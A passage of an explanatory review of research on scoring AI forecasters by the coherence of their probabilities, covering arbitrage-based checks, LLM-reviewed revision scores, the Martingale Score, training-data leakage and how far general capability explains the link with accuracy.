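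These intervals assume that the forecasters are independent, but they are not. GPT-4o appears both with and without written reasoning, and it probably makes many of the same mistakes both times. The three Llama models are also closely related. If we count the 14 forecasters on the market questions as nine independent ones, one for each model version, the interval for the best combined result, 0.85, widens from about 0.58–0.95 to about 0.43–0.97. The news questions add no new forecasters, so a quirk of one model can affect both sets of results.

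The forecasters could not search, so models with more recent training data knew more about the summer of 2024, which distorts the comparison of their accuracy. Paleka and colleagues warn that a stronger model may therefore have a worse Brier score than a weaker one. Coherence scores don't reward knowledge of recent news, so these differences in training data could hide a real link between coherence and accuracy. They could also exaggerate it if the more coherent models happened to have the more recent data.

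A model's training data may extend past its stated cutoff. In their later paper, Paleka, Goel and colleagues tested the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, whose stated cutoff was October 2023. When they told it that its knowledge ran to November 2023, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that month. They note that it could have guessed, because newspapers had discussed a possible visit in October. They consider it safest to use only questions that resolved after a model's release. The 2024 study does not meet this standard, because that version of GPT-4o dates from 6 August and the market questions began resolving in May.

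Paleka, Goel and colleagues list the news questions among the datasets with this kind of bias. They find that even after a model has varied the details, many such questions are too specific for anyone to have asked them in advance. One question in the 2024 paper is whether a listeria outbreak linked to Boar's Head deli meat would cause more than five deaths by August 2024. A forecaster may do well on such questions partly by recognising their type, a skill that may have little to do with coherence or with forecasting in general.

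Some of the answers are also wrong, though Perplexity's error rate was below 5% when the researchers tested it on questions with known outcomes. A wrong answer raises the error most for forecasters that were confident and right, adding 0.90 to the squared error of a correct 95% forecast but only 0.40 to that of a correct 70% forecast. The researchers chose the Brier score over a logarithmic one because the logarithmic score would have penalized these cases even more.

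Because o1-preview was so expensive, the researchers ran it on only 50 groups per check, a tenth as many as the others. Its coherence scores are therefore much noisier, which matters when it is one of only 12 or 14 data points. Random error usually weakens a correlation, so this noise is no reason to think the link is overstated.

An error in the prompt could instead have strengthened the correlation between coherence and accuracy for a reason unrelated to forecasting. The forecasters that wrote out their reasoning were instructed to give a small probability if they thought it "unlikely the question resolves NO", which is backwards. Most models probably worked out what it meant, but a model that sometimes followed it literally would have reversed some of its answers, making it both less coherent and less accurate. The researchers published every forecast with its reasoning, so others could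 check how often this happened.

Two results in the same paper limit what the correlations can show. The Brier scores also correlated, though less closely, with error rates on a general-knowledge exam. Making one forecaster more coherent on particular checks did not reliably make it more accurate.

### Newer forecasters

The researchers caution that they tested few forecasters and can't promise that the pattern will hold for later ones. They also hoped to include a forecaster that searches the news, as most serious ones now do, but they couldn't run the leading published system because a news service it relied on had cut off the access it needed.

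Newer evidence is mixed on how often good forecasters still break these rules. FutureSearch argues in *The best forecasters agree with themselves* (2026) that such checks catch only very bad forecasters, and that agents built on the best current models rarely fail them outright. If so, those agents' scores from single rules would all be near zero and could not rank them. But in November 2026 Yuan and colleagues found that their GPT-5.1 forecaster, when asked related questions separately, still contradicted itself on negations, on sets of outcomes of which exactly one must happen, and on events that imply one another.

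The disagreement may come partly from which rules each study tests. Andrews and Sarkar found that more coherent models tended to be more accurate across 15 newer models, and they describe the 2024 study as checking only selected properties. A forecaster can pass separate tests of ten rules even when no single probability distribution fits all its answers.

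## Scores from a complete set of related events

Suppose a forecaster gives each of three companies a 50% chance of going bankrupt next year, and gives every pair a 0% chance of both going bankrupt. The forecasts for any two companies are consistent, because they imply that exactly one will go bankrupt and that each is equally likely to be the one. But this cannot hold for all three pairs, because at least two of the three companies must have the same outcome. A test that checks only two companies at a time will not detect this inconsistency.

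A bettor who considers all three companies together can still profit. The bettor trades one ticket for each of the six forecasts, and each ticket pays a sixth of a dollar if its event happens. The bettor sells the three tickets on single companies for a total of 25 cents and gets the three tickets on pairs for free. If one company fails, the bettor pays out 16.7 cents. If two fail, the bettor pays out 33.3 cents and collects 16.7 cents. If none or all three fail, the net payout is zero. The profit is at least 8.3 cents.

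Dragonevskiy proves that checks on small groups of events can understate a forecaster's full incoherence but never overstate it. But checking a long list of arbitrary statements for full coherence is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast as the list grows. Andrews and Sarkar avoid this by choosing events that depend on only a few possible outcomes, so they can check all the relationships at once.

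Andrews explains in his paper on label-free evaluation that de Finetti's theorem works in both directions, so if a forecaster scores zero on a complete check, the same answers would pass any other coherence test. The check needs no outcomes, so researchers can also write as many questions as they like. But a zero score applies only to the answers collected. Further questions could still reveal a contradiction, and adding events to a set can raise the score but never lower it.

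### The largest guaranteed profit

Andrews and Sarkar ask about a stock's return on the next trading day. They divide the return by the standard deviation of the stock's returns over the previous 60 trading days. The result, z, will fall into exactly one of four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or above. These ranges form 14 events: four single ranges, six pairs and four groups of three.

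The forecaster gives event i the probability pᵢ, and the bettor stakes an amount bᵢ on it, which is negative if the bettor sells. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens when the return lands in range j, and 0 if it does not. The coherence score, which Andrews and Sarkar call the arbitrage profit, is

ℓ = max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], where Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

The inner part is the bettor's profit in the worst of the four outcomes. The outer part maximizes this profit over all stakes that total at most one unit. This is a linear program, meaning that its goal and limits are weighted sums of the unknowns, and standard software solves it exactly.

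In one particularly incoherent set of answers, the forecaster gave a probability of 0.4000 to a z between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a z between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a z between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but they total only 0.7833. The bettor buys a third of a ticket on each of the two narrow ranges for a total of 0.2611 and sells a third of a ticket on the wide range for 0.2722. Whatever the stock does, the payouts cancel, and the bettor keeps about 0.0111.

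As with the election forecasts, the profit equals the largest gap between the stated probabilities and the nearest coherent ones. Raising the two narrow forecasts by 0.0111 and lowering the wide one by the same amount makes the sum correct, and no coherent set is closer to the stated probabilities.

If every stated probability is within d of the corresponding probability in some coherent set, then bets that total one unit earn at most d on average under that set's probabilities, so they can't guarantee a profit of more than d. Conversely, if no coherent set comes closer than d, then some combination of bets guarantees a profit of at least d, by the minimax theorem, a standard result about games with opposed players.

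This score grows in proportion to the size of the contradiction, while the 2024 study's arbitrage score grows roughly with its square. This score also depends only on the worst contradiction, so a forecaster with one bad contradiction can score the same as a forecaster with several equally bad ones.

On these 14 events, a forecaster that answers 50% to everything scores 0.25, because the bettor can sell it a quarter of a ticket on each of the four ranges, collect 50 cents, and pay out 25 cents whichever range occurs.

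### Fifteen models on 100 stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar drew 50 trading dates between 15 August and 23 December 2025 and picked two stocks on each, giving 100 stock-days. They showed each model the stock's previous 60 returns, with real dates but without the company's name, and asked for the probability of one event. Each question went to a separate session, as if different users were asking. Asking about 14 events for each stock-day produced 1,400 forecasts per model. GPT-OSS-120B's score is the average over five such runs.

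The 15 models included five versions of Claude, three of GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and several open-weight models. All ran with their providers' default reasoning settings.

| Measure | Lowest (best) | Highest (worst) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean arbitrage profit | 0.0021 (GPT-OSS-120B) | 0.1994 (Mistral Small 3.2) |
| Mean Brier score | 0.1966 | 0.2157 |

The arbitrage profits differ by a factor of nearly 100, while the worst Brier score is only about 10% above the best. GPT-OSS-120B's average profit of 0.0021 is small but not a product of rounding. The models gave four decimal places, so rounding can create a profit of at most 0.00005. GPT-OSS-120B's profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days.

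Mistral Small 3.2 was nearly as incoherent as a forecaster that answers 50% to everything.

GPT-OSS-120B, released in August 2025, scored better on coherence than much later models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The default settings may allow some models more reasoning than others, so this compares forecasters as their providers configure them.

The two rankings nevertheless agree closely, with a rank correlation of 0.9143 across 15 models. With a correlation that high, no model's two ranks can differ by more than six places, so GPT-OSS-120B, first for coherence, must have come seventh or better for accuracy, and Mistral Small 3.2, last for coherence, must have come ninth or worse. If the models were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from roughly 0.7 to 0.98. Ten of the 15 come from OpenAI or Anthropic, so they are not fully independent,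 but the link is still much firmer than in the 2024 study.

### How little the Brier scores depend on foresight

Whether a stock will rise or fall tomorrow is close to unpredictable, so knowing more about the company or the economy helps a model little on these questions. Simple rules that use no information about the stock show how much of the difference in accuracy could come from something other than such knowledge.

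| Forecasting rule | Arbitrage profit | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% for every event | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 25% for each range, added up for wider events | 0 | 0.214 |
| Normal-curve rates for each range, added up for wider events | 0 | about 0.20 |

The first two Brier scores are the same whatever the stock does. The third rule assigns a probability of about 16% to each outer range and 34% to each inner one, and its expected score is 0.205 if returns follow the normal curve. Real daily returns cluster more tightly around zero. If three quarters of them fell within one standard deviation, split evenly above and below zero, the rule's expected score would be 0.198, compared with 0.196 for a forecaster that knew those frequencies exactly.

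The 15 models' scores, from 0.1966 to 0.2157, fit almost entirely between a forecaster that knows the usual frequencies and one that treats the four ranges as equally likely. The models could therefore differ this much in accuracy without any of them having the slightest foresight about individual stocks. (Some foresight is possible, because turbulent days tend to follow other turbulent days and the 60 past returns reveal recent turbulence.)

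In terms of Satopää and colleagues' model, forecasters here probably differ little in information, which coherence scores don't measure, and a lot in noise and bias. This makes a strong correlation between coherence and accuracy more likely. The correlation may not be as strong on questions about elections or wars, where one forecaster can know far more than another.

Even on stock returns, language models make systematic errors that don't necessarily create contradictions. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) found in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* that models forecasting returns put too much weight on recent performance, although returns tend to reverse over short periods. Better prompts did not easily remove this error, and the models were also too optimistic. If a model overestimates the probability of a rise and underestimates the probability of a fall by the same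 amount, the two probabilities still add up to 100%.

### The share that is arithmetic

Some of the agreement between the rankings is unavoidable. Predd and colleagues proved that moving forecasts to the nearest coherent set lowers their total squared error by at least the squared distance moved. This applies directly here because the Brier score covers the same 14 events as the coherence score.

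Mistral Small 3.2's mean profit of 0.1994 means that, on an average stock-day, at least one of its 14 forecasts was 0.1994 or more away from any coherent set. Squaring that gap and spreading it over 14 events gives

0.1994² / 14 ≈ 0.0028

Coherent forecasts would have lowered its Brier score by at least this much, which is about 15% of the range between the best and worst models. The calculation also holds when the profit varies from day to day, because the average of the squares is never smaller than the square of the average.

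The true minimum saving is twice as high. A guaranteed profit needs at least two bets, and the best combination never puts more than half the stake on one event, so the contradiction must involve at least two forecasts, whose squared gaps add up to at least 2 × 0.1994². The minimum saving is therefore 0.0057, or about 30% of the range. The actual saving was probably no more than about 0.019, because a larger saving would have made a repaired Mistral more accurate than every other model in the study.

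For most of the ranked models, however, incoherence has a much smaller direct effect on accuracy. A model with a profit of 0.01 on every stock-day would normally lower its Brier score by at most 0.0001 if its forecasts became coherent. Differences in accuracy among the more coherent models must therefore come mostly from errors that their contradictions may indicate but do not cause, such as noise that affects related answers in the same way.

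### Remembered outcomes and other limits

Andrews and Sarkar chose dates after the release of GPT-OSS-120B so that it could not have learned the outcomes in training. Several of the other models have training data that run past the end of the sample. A model that had memorized a return would give every event a probability of 0 or 1, and its forecasts would be both perfectly accurate and perfectly coherent. Memorization could therefore create a correlation between the two scores that would disappear in forecasts of outcomes the models had not seen.

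A model that otherwise scored 0.2157 on average would score about 0.196, matching the best model, if it recalled the exact outcome on only one stock-day in eleven. Withholding the company's name made such recall harder, but the prompts gave real dates, and a model trained on later news might remember that the whole market fell on a particular day. GPT-OSS-120B had no access to the outcomes, so memory cannot explain why it was the most coherent. The clearest way to test whether memory affected the correlation would be to recompute it using only models released before the sample begins.

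The score also depends on which events the researchers ask about. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about two stocks together and added 16 joint events, such as both stocks falling sharply on the same day, its arbitrage profit rose by an average of 0.0024, more than its entire score on single stocks. To check that the extra questions alone were not responsible, they compared two kinds of sets, each with eight events. In one kind, the joint events included all the parts of one single-stock event, so their probabilities had to add up to its probability. These sets produced more incoherence than the sets that did not include all the parts, by 0.00097 for two stocks and 0.0021 for two days.

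Andrews and Sarkar ran these experiments, and those with different prompts, only on GPT-OSS-120B. They acknowledge that they have not shown the models' ranking would hold under other conditions. They also caution that results on stock returns give no direct evidence about other domains.

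## Scores for implausible combinations and predictable belief updates

A forecaster can obey every law of probability and still give answers that make little sense together. FutureSearch gives the example of a forecaster that puts an 8% chance on Russia invading a European country other than Ukraine and a 7% chance on Russia invading Austria. A bettor can't exploit these forecasts, because the chance for Austria alone is lower than the chance for the whole group. But they imply that if Russia invades another European country, there is an 87.5% chance (7/8) that it invades Austria, which is absurd.

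This would become an ordinary contradiction if the forecaster were also asked how likely Russia is to invade Austria if it invades another European country. The forecaster would presumably say something like 2%, and the conditional check would then require a forecast of 8% × 2% = 0.16% for Austria, not 7%. FutureSearch doesn't ask that question. Instead, it has a language model review the forecasts and judge which combinations are implausible.

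### How revisions become a score

The reviewing model works through a large batch of finished forecasts. According to FutureSearch's *Does each forecaster hold one world model?*, it groups related questions into themes, checks the forecasts in each theme against a single view of the world, and revises those that don't fit. For the Russian forecasts, a sensible revision would raise the 8% a little and cut the 7% a lot.

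The score is the average size of the revisions in percentage points:

score = (100/N) · Σ |p′ᵢ − pᵢ|

N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the original forecast and p′ᵢ is the revised one. If the reviewing model changed 8% to 9% and 7% to 0.5%, the changes would total 7.5 points over two questions, for a score of 3.75. Lower is better, and a forecaster whose forecasts are all left unchanged scores zero.

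The review follows the order in which the forecasts were due, so each revision draws only on questions that the forecaster could already have seen. Otherwise, later questions could reveal the answers to earlier ones. For example, a June question about whether a ceasefire will last until August reveals that the two sides agreed to one. In eight revisions, the reviewing model reached one number in its reasoning but recorded another, usually just its first digit. FutureSearch corrected these errors.

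Most questions have no related questions in the batch, so the reviewing model leaves their forecasts unchanged. The average therefore hides much larger changes to individual forecasts. Over 1,430 questions, a score of 0.96 is about 1,370 points of revision in total, which could mean ten-point changes to 137 forecasts and none to the rest. Scores are also comparable only between forecasters that answered the same questions, because a batch with more related questions gives the reviewing model more to revise.

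### Forecasting from inside the past

FutureSearch tested the score on BTF-3, the third edition of its pastcasting benchmark. Wildman, Bosse and colleagues (2025) introduced the design in *Bench to the Future*. Each question comes with tens of thousands of saved web pages, which the forecaster searches from a simulated present date before giving a probability. Researchers can grade the forecast immediately because the outcome is already known. Wildman and colleagues report that this method can produce results comparable to those of forecasters who used the live internet on open questions.

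BTF-3 had 1,907 questions when Epoch AI described it, and FutureSearch has since expanded it to 2,386. The simulated dates fall in late April and May 2026, and the questions resolve over the following months. The server enforces separate cutoff dates for each question, so a forecaster can't retrieve later pages. This is safer than searching the live web with a date filter. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) points out that such filters depend on unreliable information about when pages appeared and let some later material through.

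FutureSearch's search tool may still leak information about later events. It runs a live search, then removes any page that is not in the saved collection, but the live search engine's ranking may already reflect those events. After a strike has happened, for example, the engine may rank an old article that predicted it above the many that did not.

Using saved pages also doesn't remove what a model learned in training. The questions in the previous edition, BTF-2, dated from October 2025. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, note that Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data run to January 2026, appeared to use knowledge from after that date when it answered them.

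### Nine research agents

FutureSearch compared nine forecasters on the 1,430 yes-or-no questions all nine had answered. Each was a research agent, a language model that spent several minutes and about a dollar per forecast searching and reading dozens of pages. All the models FutureSearch names in the comparison come from Anthropic or OpenAI.

The forecaster built on Claude Opus 5 needed the least revision, 0.96 points per question, and had the best Brier score. The one built on Claude Sonnet 5 needed the most, 2.04 points, and had the worst. Across all nine, the rank correlation between the revision score and the Brier score was 0.85. (FutureSearch adds that its measure separates more pairs of forecasters than the Brier score does.)

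If the nine forecasters were independent, a 95% confidence interval for that correlation would run from roughly 0.3 to 0.97, but some are the same model in a different configuration. The correlation also depends a lot on the two forecasters that both measures rank first and last. Among the other seven it is about 0.68, which is too weak, with so few forecasters, to rule out chance.

FutureSearch says in *The shared world model behind every forecast* that it did not expect the link with accuracy. It built the revision step to improve forecasts and noticed the correlation afterwards. The correlation therefore comes from one set of results and still needs a test on new ones. FutureSearch could run that test now, because its leaderboard has since gained several hundred questions and forecasters built on models such as GPT-6 Astra and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3.

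The implausible combinations directly add little to forecast error. The revisions lowered Sonnet 5's Brier score by only 0.0031, while the gap between Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 on the current yes-or-no questions is 0.023. If the link between the revision score and accuracy is real, the score must mostly reflect errors that the revisions do not correct.

### Did Claude Opus 5 know the answers?

Claude Opus 5 has training data up to May 2026, later than that of any other model on the leaderboard and very close to the dates of the questions. As in the stock-return test, outcomes seen in training would make its forecasts more accurate and more consistent. FutureSearch looked for signs of this in four ways.

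- **Recall.** It asked the model to pick the winners of events in May 2026, including the Kentucky Derby and the Eurovision Song Contest. The model got all five wrong, and also missed the winner of April's Masters golf tournament. Its usable knowledge seemed to fade around March.
- **Timing.** Leaked answers should help most on questions that resolved soon after the training data ended. But Opus 5's lead over other models was smaller on questions that resolved within days of late May than on those that resolved six weeks later.
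- **Confidence.** A model that knows the outcomes should be nearly certain unusually often. Opus 5 gave fewer forecasts of at least 98% certainty than most of the others.
- **Sources.** In its biggest wins, every source that mattered to its argument predated the question, and the other forecasters could have found it too. Most of these wins were correct "no" forecasts on whether something would happen by a deadline.

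The recall test is the most persuasive, even with only six events, because a model that can't name the winner of a famous race is unlikely to have memorized whether an obscure regulator met its deadline. The timing and confidence checks are weaker because they rely only on patterns in the forecasts. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) examines the standard check of this sort, which compares a model's scores before and after its training data end. Four leading models failed it on questions that resolved after their training data ended, so they could not have memorized the answers. Models legitimately have more information about the months just before their cutoff, and this produces the same pattern as leaked answers. Zhang and Stadie prove that no passive backtest can separate either leaked answers or this legitimate knowledge from genuine skill. They recommend comparing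 the questions with a matched set known to be free of leaks.

FutureSearch accepts that Opus 5 may have benefited from knowing the spring's news, which could have helped it target its research. Even without Opus 5, the rank correlation among the remaining eight forecasters is about 0.79. A difference in training cutoff also can't explain why Sonnet 5 came last, because Claude Opus 4.8 has the same January 2026 cutoff and did better.

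A separate concern is the reviewing model, which FutureSearch does not name in its account of the test. The checks on Opus 5 covered it only as a forecaster. If the reviewing model's training data extended into the summer of 2026, it might have recognized some forecasts as wrong and called them implausible. Reviewing in date order would not prevent this, because the order controls which questions the model sees, not what it already knows.

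### How much of the score is the reviewer's opinion

Even without leaks, the score depends on the reviewing model's judgement. The laws of probability don't make 87.5% too high for Austria, so the reviewing model must rely on its own estimate of how likely Russia is to attack one country rather than another. Its revisions therefore measure both how badly a forecaster's answers fit together and how far they are from the reviewing model's estimates. If the reviewing model is a good forecaster, forecasters with similar estimates will tend to be accurate, whether or not their answers are unusually consistent.

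FutureSearch's discussion shows how hard it is to separate consistency from the quality of individual forecasts. It says that a forecaster answering 50% to everything would be perfectly consistent and useless, so the measure relies on the individual forecasts being reasonable. But a reasonably capable reviewing model would surely object to a 50% chance of Russia invading Austria. It would then be correcting a single bad forecast, which is not what FutureSearch set out to measure.

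Researchers could have the same reviewing model revise each forecast without seeing any related questions, then check whether the size of those revisions predicted accuracy equally well. If it did, comparing forecasts would add nothing. They could also repeat the review with models from several companies to see whether each model favours forecasters built on its own family of models.

FutureSearch also argues that forecasts are unlikely to be both consistent and wrong, because it would take effort to make many individually defensible errors that all point in the same direction. But a single mistaken belief can easily produce such errors. A forecaster that wrongly expects a ceasefire to hold will be too optimistic about troop withdrawals, prisoner exchanges and oil prices, and these forecasts will be consistent with one another.

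Evidence from Liptay and colleagues at FutureSearch suggests that good forecasters do make mistakes like this. They asked a forecaster built on Claude Opus 4.6 whether Nigerian university lecturers would hold a nationwide strike of at least a week by the end of 2025. It gave a probability of 72%, and 75% in a second run, largely because the union's president had threatened a total strike. The union instead suspended a short warning strike in October and signed an agreement with the government in December. A stronger forecaster they had built gave 30% because it took account of progress in the negotiations. If the weaker one had also answered questions about talks, pay and university closures, the weight it gave the threat would probably have affected all of those answers too.

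It is less clear how common such errors are. Human experts reviewed 130 of the Opus 4.6 forecaster's weakest forecasts and found significant errors of strategic reasoning in 24. Many of these involved misjudging what leaders wanted or whether they would do what they had said. Most of the other 106 were good forecasts that scored poorly because of how the questions resolved.

FutureSearch also has a commercial interest in the result. Its product documentation, *World Modeling*, describes the revision step as running by default on customers' forecasts and presents the amount of revision as a sign of accuracy. Outsiders can check some of the firm's work, because it has published the question set and an online tool that shows every revision for five of the nine forecasters, with the reviewing model's reasons.

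### Changes of mind that can be foreseen

FutureSearch's score needs a large set of related questions, but the Martingale Score (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) can be calculated without any. It tests whether a forecaster's starting view on each question predicts how that view will change as the forecaster reasons.

A rational forecaster's starting view should not predict this. A forecaster that says 70% now, but expects to say 80% after thinking for longer, already has a reason to say 80%. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, illustrate the idea with two tosses of a fair coin. Before the tosses, the chance of two heads is 25%. After the first toss it will be either 50% or 0%, with equal probability, and the average of those is 25%. The forecaster is certain to change its mind, but it cannot know in which direction. In mathematics,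 a sequence with this property is a martingale:

E[Δb | b_prior] = 0

Here b_prior is the starting probability and Δb is the later probability minus the starting one. He and colleagues test the property by fitting a straight line across many questions:

Δb = β₀ + β₁ · b_prior + ε

The last term, ε, is the variation the line does not explain. The Martingale Score is the estimated slope, β₁. A positive score means high initial forecasts tend to rise further and low ones tend to fall further, a pattern He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. A negative score means forecasts tend to move back towards the middle.

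The table shows two invented forecasters that answer the same four questions.

| Starting forecast | Final forecast, entrenched forecaster | Final forecast, drifting forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14% | 30% |
| 40% | 38% | 50% |
| 60% | 62% | 70% |
| 80% | 86% | 90% |
| **Martingale Score** | **0.2** | **0** |

The average starting forecast is 50%. For the entrenched forecaster, we multiply each change by its starting forecast minus 50, which gives 180 + 20 + 20 + 180 = 400. Dividing by the sum of the squared distances from 50, 2,000, gives 0.2, so a forecast that starts ten points higher rises by two points more.

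The drifting forecaster adds ten points to every forecast. Its changes are completely predictable, yet it scores zero because β₀ absorbs a constant shift. Augenblick and Rabin note that their own test would similarly pass a forecaster that always moved from 50% to 75%. Any single test of the martingale property misses some errors.

### The test against Brier scores

He and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and two models each from DeepSeek and the Llama 4 family. They ran each model with an instruction to question its own views, with an instruction to argue only for what it already believed, and with neither. They also tested each model both when it reasoned step by step and when it debated a copy of itself. The forecasting questions came from Metaculus and Polymarket.

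With step-by-step reasoning, all 18 combinations of model and instruction had positive scores on the forecasting questions, and 15 were statistically distinguishable from zero. The average score was 0.037 per reasoning step, so at each step a forecast of 80% rose by about 1.1 points more than a forecast of 50%, which can add up over many steps. With debate, scores were negative in 12 of the 18 combinations, and none was clearly different from zero.

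To check whether the score predicts accuracy, they treated each combination of a model, an instruction and a way of reasoning as one data point, based on more than 100 questions. The six models gave 36 points on forecasting, 18 for each way of reasoning. They compared the Brier score with the absolute value of the Martingale Score, so −0.04 counted as just as bad as 0.04. The two were positively correlated. For step-by-step forecasting, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponded to a Brier score worse than 0.25.

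He and colleagues ran regressions that predicted the Brier score from the absolute Martingale Score while holding other factors fixed, including the subject area, the way of reasoning, the model and the instruction. They report that a higher absolute score still went with worse accuracy and explained a significant part of the differences in accuracy. Because the model was held fixed, the link can't come only from some models being better than others.

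Still, the evidence is modest. Most of the step-by-step forecasters can't have been much better than one that always answers 50%. Some were worse, and Paleka and colleagues' study would have excluded them. One of the three instructions was also meant to damage the models' reasoning. It raised GPT-4o's score from 0.0018 to 0.0896, and points like that can create much of a slope, at least when the analysis doesn't hold the instruction fixed.

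He and colleagues also did not find the link in the other area where they could measure accuracy, predicting whether a conference would accept a paper. They suggest that acceptance decisions are too noisy to serve as correct answers. They may be right, but forecasting is still the only area with a demonstrated link, although the abstract describes the result more broadly.

### Whose belief changed?

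A more basic difficulty is that He and colleagues had GPT-4o read the reasoning and assign a probability to every step, instead of asking the forecaster for its own. They instructed GPT-4o to judge "as an independent third-party observer" and to record its own initial belief before the first step. The starting belief is therefore GPT-4o's first impression of the question, which may differ from that of the model under test. A high score may partly mean that the reasoning was good at persuading GPT-4o of what it already thought.

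The researchers compared GPT-4o's readings with those of other judges. The correlations were between 0.75 and 0.78 for three other language models, and 0.88 and 0.72 for two people who each read about 20 problems. The judges therefore read the reasoning in similar ways, but their readings may not match the forecaster's own probabilities.

Random error in the judge's readings of starting views also makes the slope more negative, because a view read as too high by chance will tend to be followed by a lower reading. If the true starting views have a standard deviation of 25 points, the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 5 points, and those errors do not carry over to later readings, a perfectly rational forecaster would score about −0.038. That is as large as the average effect He and colleagues found, but in the opposite direction, and they would count it as a fault because they use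 absolute values.

Asking the forecaster directly for a probability before and after it reasons would avoid both problems. The score needs only those two probabilities for each question, enough questions to estimate a slope, and starting forecasts that differ from one another.

Even then, a good Martingale Score would not guarantee good forecasts. A forecaster that never changes its mind scores exactly zero, however wrong it is and however much evidence it ignores. A bad score also doesn't always mean that the final forecasts are bad. Suppose a forecaster's first answers to two questions are 40% and 60%, and careful reasoning moves them to the correct 30% and 70%. Its score would be 1, which is extremely high, even though both forecasts improved. The score can show that the first and final forecasts are inconsistent, but not which of them is wrong.

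Human forecasters seem to err in the other direction. Augenblick and Rabin studied more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their forecasts moved about 20% more than their growing certainty justified, which suggests they tended to swing back towards 50%. People whose forecasts moved too much on one question also tended to do the same on others, so this seems to be a stable trait, as it must be for a score of this kind to rank forecasters.

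Nobody has yet shown that this holds for the AI forecasters now in use. He and colleagues studied how models' beliefs changed while they reasoned without new evidence. Current research agents update their beliefs mostly as they read, and a forecaster can misjudge the weight of a news report without tending to entrench its first opinion.

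## General capability as an explanation of the correlations

In FutureSearch's comparison, the forecaster built on Claude Opus 5 was both the most consistent and the most accurate. But Opus 5 is also a very strong model in general, so a buyer could have guessed this result without seeing any forecasts.

General capability could explain the correlation in any comparison across models. More training may make a model reason better, and better reasoning may separately make it contradict itself less and judge evidence about the future more accurately. Coherence and accuracy would then rise together in any group of models of varying capability, and a coherence score would add no predictive information beyond an ordinary benchmark.

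If general capability explains the correlations, the more coherent models should be no more accurate than others of equal general capability. They should still be more accurate if contradictions reflect something more specific, such as noise in a model's forecasts that a general benchmark doesn't measure.

### Larger models contradict themselves less

There is good evidence for the first half of the explanation, that stronger models are more coherent. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested models from five families, with about 0.1 to 15 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). In one example, a speaker's favourite author is either Jane Austen or William Shakespeare. The researchers recorded the probability that a model gave to each name, with and without the remark "I prefer reading social observers". They also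 recorded the probability it gave to an admirer of each author making that remark.

Bayes' rule ties these numbers together. If c₁ and c₂ are the two authors and x is the remark, then

log [P(c₁|x) / P(c₂|x)] − log [P(c₁) / P(c₂)] = log [P(x|c₁) / P(x|c₂)]

The left side is how far the model's odds moved when it read the remark, and the right side is how far they should have moved. Imran and colleagues calculated both sides for 6,460 cases and used the correlation between them as the measure of coherence, so a higher score means more coherence. A Llama model with 1.2 billion parameters scored 0.66, and one with 8 billion scored 0.74. Across all the models, the score correlated at 0.906 with the logarithm of model size. It also correlated significantly with scores on four of six general benchmarks.

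However, a model would get a perfect score on this measure if it always moved its odds in the right direction but only half as far as it should, even though a bettor could still profit from its probabilities. All the models moved their odds too little. In the larger Llama model, the odds shifted by about 0.46 for every 1.0 that Bayes' rule required. The researchers also tested only base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, and they measured the probabilities of words, not forecasts.

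A test of current models points the same way. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven models short sets of records, such as a news source's history of true and false reports. Separate queries then asked how likely a new claim was, how likely the source was to be careful, and how likely the claim was if the source was careful or careless. The answers must satisfy

P(claim) = P(careful) · P(claim | careful) + P(careless) · P(claim | careless)

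The average gap between the two sides was about 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Measured in log-odds, the gap was 0.12 for Opus 5.5 and 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, fast model from the same generation. Potash constructed the problems so that each had an exact right answer. The more coherent models also made smaller errors, as the capability explanation predicts, with a rank correlation of about 0.85 across the seven models. More reasoning does not seem to be the cause, since the two most coherent models wrote 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while three less coherent ones wrote 4,400 to 7,200.

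### How closely accuracy follows general benchmarks

The other half of the explanation is that stronger models forecast better. *ForecastBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the contest, compared Brier scores with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The correlation was −0.68, so models with higher ratings tended to have lower (better) Brier scores.

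More recent work relies on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks in coding, mathematics, knowledge and other areas into one number. The choice between this index and Arena ratings matters little, because the correlation between them is 0.934, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) report a rank correlation of 0.681 between Epoch's index and accuracy on ForecastBench for 23 models. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.4 to 0.85.

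Lee and colleagues also measured this link in a setting where neither news nor memory could help. Models read a report on a game of Freeciv, a strategy game, after 60 turns and forecast what would happen later in the same game. Across 31 models, the index had a rank correlation of 0.48 with accuracy on yes-or-no questions. The correlation was highest (0.63) for questions 30 turns ahead and lowest (0.29) for questions 150 turns ahead. Accuracy on ForecastBench's questions about real statistics had a correlation of 0.43 with accuracy in the game. General benchmarks therefore predicted accuracy in the game about as well as a real forecasting record did, which is the strongest evidence for the capability explanation.

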